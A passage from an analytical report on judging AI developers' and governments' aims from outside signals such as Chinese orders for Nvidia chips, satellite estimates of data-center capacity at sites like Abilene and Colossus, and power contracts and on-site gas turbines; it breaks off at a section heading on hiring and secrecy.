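ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent next sought Nvidia's H20, asking in early 2025 for around a million chips, ideally by the end of May, according to Nikkei Asia. This was an order, though people often describe it as a stockpile. When Washington imposed a license requirement in April, Nvidia had delivered only part of the order, worth several billion dollars. Nikkei Asia values the three companies' orders at more than $12 billion, while MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) relays a figure of at least $16 billion for a wider group. The $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia expected, reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump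 ban* (Lim, 2025), at least confirms from the seller's side that the business at stake was large.

According to Nikkei Asia, an H20 is about a tenth as powerful as an H100 for training, so the order of a million H20s would on paper provide about as much training compute as 100,000 H100s.

The two governments reversed roles over the more powerful H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and Washington began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. That same month, Beijing asked some companies to stop ordering the chip. By May the United States had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. American reluctance doesn't explain the delay, since The Information's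 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that a senior official pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Chinese regulators relented slightly in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, but Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, off the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, so these chips would have raised Chinese companies' lawful holdings by roughly half from their level at the end of 2025.

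Later that month, Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the company gave no reason. An analyst who estimated Chinese compute from US licenses would have been badly wrong for most of 2026. The analyst also could not have told from Nvidia's revenue how many of the chips were switched on.

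Chinese companies had meanwhile turned to less powerful chips that comply with the export rules. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than 3 million of one such product, the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Customers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they want, so large orders can overstate their plans.

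On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its controls to rented compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals around 750 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for exports to five more countries where officials fear diversion. Epoch AI's figures for China exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. License applications could give US officials some of this missing information, but it may not become public.

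### Why an expected ban hides the purpose

Each of these rushes looks like preparation for something. But a buyer that expects a ban has a good reason to stockpile whatever the chips are for. Suppose a company will need a chip next year and is deciding whether to buy it now. Let p be the probability that a ban arrives first, L the loss from having to do without the chip, and h the extra cost of buying early, including storage, interest and the chip's falling value. The company should buy now if

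p × L > h

The purpose of the chip affects the decision only through L, the loss from not having it. If buying early costs $3,000 per chip, a commercial company that would lose $10,000 without the chip stockpiles when it thinks a ban is more than 30% likely. A state program that values the same loss at $30,000 stockpiles when it thinks a ban is more than 10% likely. If both put the probability at 20%, only the state program buys early, so an observer can identify it by its order. At 80%, both buy early, and an observer can't tell them apart.

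The H20 buyers were in the second position. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the curb and that every major company had been stockpiling. If an observer thinks a company would order a year's supply with probability 0.95 as part of a crash program and 0.9 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Seeing the order would then raise a 10% prior for a crash program to 10.5%.

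Tencent also needed far more capacity after it began adding DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its popular messaging app, in February 2025. A commercial company that expected to lose its supplier might also want about a year's supply, to give it time to find another. A five-year supply would be stranger, because the chips would be obsolete before the company could use them all.

Stockpiling is therefore the strongest evidence of a buyer's intentions when the buyer had little reason to fear a ban. Purchases that began before US officials dropped any hints would be stronger evidence than the 7 million memory stacks from the final month. Hoarding by an American company would be too, because it faces no such controls, although it might still fear a shortage. Grunewald and Akula want Washington to give much less notice of new controls so that Chinese companies have less time to stockpile. Shorter notice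 would also make order records easier to interpret, since fewer purchases would be a response to a deadline. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after officials filed it for public inspection, although companies had expected parts of it.

### Details that would reveal more

The type of chip can suggest its use. Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong engineer, told Nikkei Asia that the H20's design suits inference, while Chinese developers train large models on H100s and H800s they bought earlier. A company that stockpiled H20s was therefore probably planning to serve customers, although the H20 was also the best chip it could legally buy. A buyer's choice is stronger evidence of its plans when it could have bought something else, as American companies can. A company that buys millions of loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must intend to make AI chips or sell the stacks to someone who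 will. Such purchases are evidence of a domestic chip industry, but they don't show what that industry's customers will do with the chips.

Networking equipment may be a better guide than chips to whether a buyer plans to train models or serve customers. Chips training one model exchange data constantly, while a company can answer customers' questions on many smaller groups of chips that hardly communicate with one another. Buying enough fast switches and cables to connect a very large cluster would therefore suggest training. Quantity matters, because a single switch is no sign of a frontier project. C4ADS found a high-speed Nvidia switch in an order for a medical AI platform at Peking University.

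Knowing who received the chips helps distinguish a state program from a commercial one, but only if the recipient is also the user. ByteDance reportedly sold about 2 billion yuan's worth of its H20 chips to Tencent and Alibaba (Gülen, 2025, *Tencent and Alibaba grab ByteDance’s Nvidia stockpile in AI power play*). Tencent wanted them partly for its chatbot. Anyone who had inferred ByteDance's plans from its purchases would have had to revise that estimate after the sale. The sale is also slight evidence against a secret program, which would be unlikely to sell scarce chips.

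Outsiders can check whether chips are installed more easily than they can check what the chips are running. About 130 megawatts are needed to run 100,000 H100s. At that rate, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need nearly 800 megawatts, which the territory cannot supply. Those chips are in storage, so for now they show only that Nvidia expected to sell them and that Beijing was in no hurry to let them in. One might expect a government running a crash program to take them at once, unless it cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers.

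The most revealing event would be a state taking chips from commercial users. Fear of a ban explains why a company buys early, but not why a government would move working chips from a popular app to a closed laboratory. China shows hints of state direction. The Information reported in July 2026, according to AsiaOne, that officials would allow companies limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might stay below 200,000. This policy rations chips by purpose and favors training, but an official who only wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, whose products were weakest at training, would do the same. The companies that received H200s were still free to train their own commercial models on them.

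## Data-center construction seen from outside

AI chips need a building with enough power and cooling, and a building big enough for a frontier system is visible from orbit. Satellite images therefore let outsiders check what companies and governments say against a source that the builder doesn't control. The chips themselves aren't visible, so analysts estimate how many the building could hold from how much heat the cooling equipment outside it could remove.

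### From an image to a number of chips

The most detailed public account of the method comes from Epoch AI, whose Frontier Data Centers Hub opened in November 2025 and is now called AI Data Centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers usually begin with a lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or a permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognized their design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder.

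The next step is to identify the parts of the site. Data halls and warehouses are both very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. A warehouse has trucks and loading bays around its edges, according to a guide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An AI data hall has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators without fans, and a substation nearby. Most of these features are visible in images at 50 centimeters per pixel, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimeters. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, show little more than cleared land and new roofs.

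Analysts can make mistakes here because designs vary. In China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), substations are often indoors. One standard Amazon design has no obvious fans outside, even though such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

Analysts then convert the cooling equipment into power. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit, its floor space and the number and size of its fans predict how much heat it can remove. The researchers then calculate

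IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The whole facility's peak power is about 1.2 times its IT power for a hyperscaler, or 1.4 times for other operators.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Even when the equipment is identified correctly, the true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller in the cases where the researchers had another figure for comparison. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those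 figures, although the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same comparisons. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts means roughly 70 to 140.

Even an accurate estimate of a data center's cooling capacity can lead an analyst to overestimate its IT power. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the seven cooling towers had a modeled capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implies. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at only 79 megawatts. Spare cooling may explain some of the difference, but an analyst using only the towers could have overestimated the IT power more than twofold.

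Finally, analysts convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

The power per chip includes the chip's share of server and network power. Converting the number of chips to H100-equivalents requires knowing their type. The image doesn't show this, so Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

Misidentifying a data center's chips can distort an estimate of its compute more than miscounting its cooling fans. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The first two buildings at Abilene, with 206 megawatts of Nvidia's newer chips, have 255,000, or 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt. The halls may also be partly empty, and for Horinger Epoch AI applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%.

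Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it because it is hard to determine the number, type and power consumption of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists study argues in response that images cannot show indoor hardware but can independently confirm visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

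Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents depend on sales records and company disclosures as well as images. They are probably least reliable where sales records are poor, as with smuggled chips.

### Abilene, building by building

The Abilene campus in Texas is unusually easy to assess because its developer, Crusoe, has disclosed a good deal about it. Epoch AI had six separate figures for one building's total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

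Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so one building holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts all eight buildings at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

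It is harder to tell when each building began to run.

| Estimated date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the newest buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | Finished exterior, neatly parked cars, Crusoe's announcement |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | A state building filing, consistent with later images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | Finished exteriors in March, Oracle's statement in April |
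| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from the pace of an earlier building |

Epoch AI has revised this timeline. On April 17, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, the equivalent of only two buildings. The third and fourth had looked complete from above in March, though with fewer cars outside than the first two. For a few weeks, the public estimate for one of the best-documented AI sites in the world was about twice the true figure.

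Oracle's September statement fits the method much better. Oracle said that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer, which is exactly six times 103. It gave no date for the other two. The latest images, from late July, show those two with roofs on but work continuing inside. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 in March looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and allowed it the same seven months to finish. Elsewhere on the same page, Building 3's start date is listed as about a month later, which would move the last two buildings from early to mid-November. Either date is reasonable, but the quarter of the current Abilene figure that comes from these two buildings is a forecast.

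At other sites, analysts have to look for signs of activity. At Horinger, colored smears on some of the cooling fans showed that the blades were moving when the satellite passed, and water vapor above the towers suggested that a building was still running months later. Heat is even better evidence. *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building at Vineland Data Center 1, which had a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place across the roof, but they were uniformly cold, which an ordinary photograph could not have shown. The building was therefore not yet running.

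### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists study, published in May 2026, compares images with company statements at two sites. One is in Ajman, in the UAE, where the data-center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt facility in October 2024 and said it had broken ground. An image from the day before the announcement confirms this.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations were unfinished. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but describes the press release as either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

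Khazna had also initially promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better. An observer relying on the first announcement would have expected the facility more than a year too early.

The other site is xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. From this equipment, Epoch AI's model estimates roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published expectation of 300 megawatts, but it is wide. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, it corresponds to anywhere from about 150,000 to 385,000 H100s. The test is also not fully independent, because the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's Hub.

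Analysts could estimate the site's power capacity more precisely from its substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 megawatts for one and 150 for another. A third looked about the same size as the second, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements show this was about right. Overhead photographs of the site also showed more gas turbines than xAI had permits for. In both cases, analysts learned most by comparing an image with a public record, and such records are scarcer in countries where local governments don't publish permits.

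### Announced and actual construction

In the spring of 2026, several groups compared data-center announcements with construction across whole countries. The Financial Times reported on April 16, based on SynMax's data, that almost 40% of US data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, and checks them against permits, public statements and interviews.

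One example is a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, with ten planned buildings, 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and a delivery date in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that in early April the builders had cleared only six plots, and only one showed signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle replied that the work was on schedule.

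They may have been using a different schedule. The developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026, and Epoch AI saw roofing under way on it in an April 14 image. Epoch AI expected the whole campus in late 2028. The project was far behind if all ten buildings were due in 2026, but possibly on time if only the first was. Delivery would only mean handing that building over to the tenant, who would still have to get the computers running. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no IT power online.

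Other studies found similar or larger gaps. Sightline Climate, a data company, estimated in February that up to half of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) calls the inflated part of such plans "bragawatts" and warns that copper and transformer markets are responding to announcements rather than deliveries.

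Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute what the Sightline figures mean. They argue that most of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to arrive in 2026, because it came from inexperienced developers who often had no financing, grid connection or equipment on order. Data City, for example, was announced at 5 gigawatts, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress.

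SemiAnalysis's year-end forecast for the data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1% in the six months to June 2026. SemiAnalysis also says that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more capacity under construction than the 5 gigawatts Sightline had found in the whole country. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, which does not address SynMax's data. But the argument explains convincingly why the headline figures were so high, since a large share of projects will always be late if the denominator includes every project announced in a press release.

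Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe real delays, which they detected from missing cooling units. The cloud company Nebius expected 100 megawatts at its New Jersey campus by the end of 2025. The shell went up very quickly, but in mid-December the second batch of chillers was still not in place, and only about 25 megawatts were running.

Announcements tend to overstate a data center's current capacity, while estimates from images and permits tend to lag behind it. Epoch AI notes that by the time a new image or filing shows a campus passing 1 gigawatt, the true figure may already be 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts. An observer can treat the estimate from the latest dated image as a rough minimum and the announced capacity as a rough maximum, as long as they don't assume that a building that looks finished is running.

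Announcing a data center takes very little effort, so an announcement is weak evidence of a company's intentions. A foreign government that added up American press releases in early 2026 would have greatly overestimated the speed of the buildup. A missed deadline is also weak evidence that a company has lost interest. Construction executives blamed the delays partly on a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, which would slow even a company in a great hurry to build.

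### What a building commits its owner to

Analysts can judge a data center's scale well from its construction, at least once they have found the site. Epoch AI's database now covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the remaining compute could be in sites below 100 megawatts that nobody has yet catalogued, so it is not necessarily secret.

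The warning time for Building 1 at Abilene was about 16 months, from the first land clearing to full operation. Longer-range forecasts are weaker. Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building at Omaha in 2028 mainly because Google has cleared enough land for them, and in May 2026 that land was still empty.

Most of the spending on a data center comes late in the project. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The owner of a finished but empty hall has therefore spent less than a third of the total, and can still delay the chips or lease the space to someone else. Heat coming from the hall indicates that servers are running, so it is much stronger evidence of commitment than a finished roof.

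Even then, outsiders may attribute the commitment to the wrong company. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then joined Crusoe to develop 900 megawatts next door. An analyst who had counted the expansion as a sign of OpenAI's ambitions would have had to reattribute it to Microsoft, and would have learned of the change from the news rather than from an image.

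Images reveal a little about a data center's purpose. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so an observer can tell which halls are probably for AI. It is much harder to tell who uses the computers and for what. According to Epoch AI, rental deals are often secret, so a site's users and their shares of the computers may stay unknown. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Even at Abilene, where the tenant is known to be OpenAI, images don't show whether the computers are used for training or inference.

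## Power contracts and on-site generation

A data center's owner has to arrange electricity long before the chips arrive, and this often leaves public records. Utility filings, air permits and purchase contracts show how much power the owner hopes to use, sometimes years before the cooling equipment on a nearly finished building shows how much it could use.

A data center owner usually gets power by asking the local utility for a grid connection, specifying the amount of power and a proposed start date. The owner can also sign a long-term purchase agreement, promising to buy a power plant's output for ten years or more, which gives some idea of how long it expects to need the power. Nuclear deals are mostly agreements of this kind, though some depend on unbuilt reactors. The owner can also put generators on or near the site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity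 reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter. The generators that arrive fastest tend to be inefficient, so buying them suggests the owner is in a hurry.

### Connection requests

Grid connection requests can be weak evidence of what developers will build. Data centers in Texas have requested 474 gigawatts, according to Stanciuc's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) puts record demand on the state's main grid at 91.1 gigawatts. It also reports that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had data-center requests for 293 gigawatts by the end of September 2026. That was almost nine times Oncor's record peak demand, which had risen by only 6% in a year.

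Developers request grid connections for far more capacity than they will build because requests are cheap. The American Public Power Association describes "phantom projects", in which a developer pursues several sites but intends to build on only one. Other developers never intend to build. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that a few million dollars used to be enough to secure a connection for a very large site, which the developer could then sell at a quick profit.

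Suppose a company wants to build one 1-gigawatt campus and applies for power at five sites. An observer who adds up the requests will count 5 gigawatts. If three developers each do this while competing for the same tenant, the queue grows by 15 gigawatts, even though only one 1-gigawatt campus will be built.

Nobody knows what share of the requests will become real loads, but Texas has begun to find out by sorting large customers into classes before studying their requests. Oncor submitted 45 gigawatts for this process, about a seventh of the 312 gigawatts in its queue, which includes other industries. Nexithon Technologies reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, conditionally classed 24 of the 45 gigawatts as base load, including 10 that were already connected, and set aside the other 21 for study. The classifications depend on a December audit of what the developers said. Power plants have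 a longer record, though the comparison is imperfect. Developers built only 13% of the generation and storage projects that joined US queues between 2000 and 2020.

A request for power is better evidence of a developer's intentions when it costs more to make. AEP Ohio, a utility facing an expected 30 gigawatts of new load, stopped signing data-center agreements in March 2023. It resumed in July 2025 with a new tariff. According to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, the tariff makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request for 12 years. A developer that applied for five campuses and built one would be paying for four it didn't use. In CSET's terms this is an installment cost, and it turns a nearly worthless signal into a fairly good one. Similar tariffs are taking shape across the United States, according to Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground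 across the US* (2026), so the same request may soon be much better evidence in one state than in a neighboring one.

### Generators instead of the grid

Developers also announce on-site power plants freely, so these announcements are less reliable evidence of intent than the plants' cost, about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing, would suggest. Thomas, who runs the energy-data company Cleanview, found 59 US data centers planning their own generation as of mid-2026.

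| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity (gigawatts) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

One of these projects, Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, is under construction, according to the company's website. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity there for months. Fermi could not raise the money without a tenant, and it had none.

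Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic, counting 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter of 2026. The two counts are compatible, because a developer can order turbines well before anything is visible on the site. Both sources expect only about 3 gigawatts to be running at the end of 2026. An order commits a developer more than an announcement does, but not completely. Holbrook and colleagues note an emerging secondary market for turbines whose original projects failed.

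On-site power also makes it harder to predict when a data center will start, because a campus can open before the utility connects it to the grid. A grid connection in Virginia's busiest data-center district can take seven years. When the local utility told the developer Vantage that a connection was many years away, Vantage brought in eight gas turbines by truck. The resulting 132-megawatt plant in Sterling, Virginia, has been running since September 2025, according to Cleanview.

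### The argument from urgency

Developers are turning to unusual sources to get power quickly. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power-generation product. Others are buying old Boeing 747 engines or hundreds of small gas engines. Paying extra for inefficient power to get it sooner could suggest that a company values time very highly and may be racing toward something more important than next year's sales.

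The first half of this argument is right. The second half depends on how much a commercial owner loses by waiting. Let E be the extra cost of fast power for a gigawatt of computing, D the number of years it saves, and m the yearly profit the owner would make in that time. An owner with no strategic aim still buys the fast power if

D × m > E

If the whole $5 billion cost of an on-site plant is extra, and the plant saves three years, the owner needs to make about $1.7 billion a year over those years to break even. Thomas estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year. Microsoft's agreement to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts falls within that range, at $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, a landlord that kept 15% of revenue as profit would more than recover the extra cost.

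Holbrook and colleagues put the revenue as high as $100 billion, with gross margins above 90%. Their figure is for a developer selling access to its own models, whereas Thomas's is closer to what the computing rents for. The $100 billion figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells such forecasts, but if it is even roughly right, a leading developer could earn back the cost of the power plant in about three weeks.

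Electricity also costs little compared with the hardware, as Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so an operator willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for the power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. A company with idle chips would pay a great deal for even a few on-site turbines.

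Vantage leases data centers to others and has no model of its own, so it was not racing to reach a breakthrough first, yet it still chose not to wait for a grid connection. Paying for speed is better evidence of a strategic aim when the owner has no customers waiting and no plausible way to rent out the capacity.

### Counting turbines at Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, started the fashion for on-site power at Colossus in Memphis. It brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days in 2024, using gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines in court, has published a detailed timeline. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* records that the county health department had no permits on file for the turbines in August 2024, and that xAI applied for a permit covering 15 of them in January 2025.

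An aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, and released in April showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation. By October 19, a satellite image analyzed by the Federation of American Scientists showed 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 the county had approved by then.

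There were legal and practical reasons for the decline, but someone watching only this site might have concluded that xAI was no longer in such a hurry. SELC had threatened to sue in June, after which xAI removed the unpermitted turbines, and the local utility was preparing to double the site's grid supply to 300 megawatts that fall. xAI was also installing turbines nearby, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. TechSpot reports Epoch AI's suggestion that xAI chose Mississippi to get faster approval.

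The Southaven plant had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to a complaint described in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). In July state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* puts the plant's capacity by then at about 1,775 megawatts. Mississippi had approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. The permits at both of xAI's sites understated what was installed, whereas developers in Texas request much more power than they will ever use.

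The turbine counts show that xAI was in a great hurry, but they are much less useful for explaining why. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies go as fast as they can because they lose potential revenue every day they are offline. That fits a race for customers, but Colossus 2 also trains Grok, and a company that wanted to reach a breakthrough before its rivals would be just as impatient.

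xAI's willingness to take legal risks might seem to favor the breakthrough. In late October 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Southaven turbines were not exempt from air permits, and the plaintiffs are seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted every one of the 27 turbines as a separate daily violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At $10 million per megawatt a year, 495 megawatts would bring in nearly $14 million a day, or around $10 million after allowing for cooling and other overheads. A company that cared only about money might well take the same risk.

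The government also has an interest. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the plant would threaten national security, and the Pentagon has a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. But at $5 billion per gigawatt, that contract would pay for the generation for only 40 megawatts of computing. The Justice Department also intervened after xAI had built the plant, so its intervention is better evidence of what officials now think of Colossus 2 than of why xAI built it.

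An observer might guess that a company racing for a breakthrough has an 80% chance of installing turbines without waiting for permits, and that a company racing for customers has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3. If the observer had given the breakthrough explanation a 10% chance, seeing 35 turbines installed this way would raise it to 13%.

### Reliability and batteries

The design of a power supply may reveal more about its purpose than how quickly the owner installed it. Thomas argues that on-site generation suits training because a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, whereas customers notice at once when a chatbot stops working. The plan at Abilene was to begin large training runs on gas power before the full grid connection was ready. According to Holbrook and colleagues, some developers expect off-grid sites to have power 99% or 99.9% of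 the time. At 99%, the computers would be down for more than three and a half days a year.

A campus with poor reliability and no backup is somewhat more likely to be for training. The inference is weaker for a large company, which can send customers' requests to another data center during an outage. Holbrook and colleagues justify off-grid power with the revenue from serving customers.

Batteries at a data center are a similar hint that it is used for training. Chips working together on one model tend to start and stop together, so the power they draw can jump or drop faster than a gas turbine can follow. S&P Global (2026) calls these loads "volatile, spiky" and lists smoothing them as one of five uses for batteries at data centers. The others include storing renewable energy and replacing diesel backup, so batteries beside a building don't prove that anyone is training a model inside.

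### Nuclear power for 2030

Meta has made nuclear power agreements in connection with Prometheus, its Ohio campus. Thomas lists 2.1 gigawatts from existing Vistra plants and a 1.2-gigawatt Oklo development that could come online around 2030. Meanwhile, in 2026, Meta's partner Williams was building 400 megawatts of off-grid gas generation for the campus.

The Oklo agreement suggests that Meta expects to want a great deal of electricity in 2030. If chips keep getting more efficient at the current rate, 1.2 gigawatts in 2030 will support as much computing as almost 8 gigawatts in 2026. But the agreement is almost no evidence about the model Meta will train next, because the power will not be available for years. Nobody has ordered the chips that will use it, and the people who will decide what to run on them may not work at Meta yet.

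An agreement like this may also be a hedge. If the buyer pays mainly for electricity it receives, it risks little when a reactor is late, and it secures a place in line if demand keeps growing. A company that expected a decisive sprint to AGI in the next two years would have less use for power in 2030, so a long horizon is slight evidence that the company is planning for ordinary business growth. But a company can plan for both, and Meta's gas turbines can be installed quickly. The turbines are better evidence of its plans for the next year or two.

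### Other buyers of steady power

Power records might also help find unannounced data centers. A large AI site uses much more electricity around the clock than most buildings, but so do smelters and chip factories. Cryptocurrency mines are an even closer match because they are also full of computers. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest using up to 500 megawatts, which is more than three of the buildings at Abilene use.

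Rapid swings in power draw might distinguish a training run from a smelter, but an observer would need readings about every second, because hourly records would average the swings out. The batteries that protect the generators would also hide much of the pattern from the utility.

An owner can stay out of the utility's records by generating all its own power. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as a relatively easy form of concealment at any scale. But gas turbines are hard to hide from people nearby. According to SELC, the first public indication that unpermitted turbines were running at Southaven came in November 2025, when residents began to complain about the noise.

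## Hiring, secrecy and security hardening

Any large computing business needs chips, buildings and electricity, but few need weapons scientists, security clearances or a ban on publishing. Hiring and secrecy might therefore be better evidence of a project's purpose than its infrastructure is. In the classic example, from 1942, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret atomic project.

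### The missing fission papers

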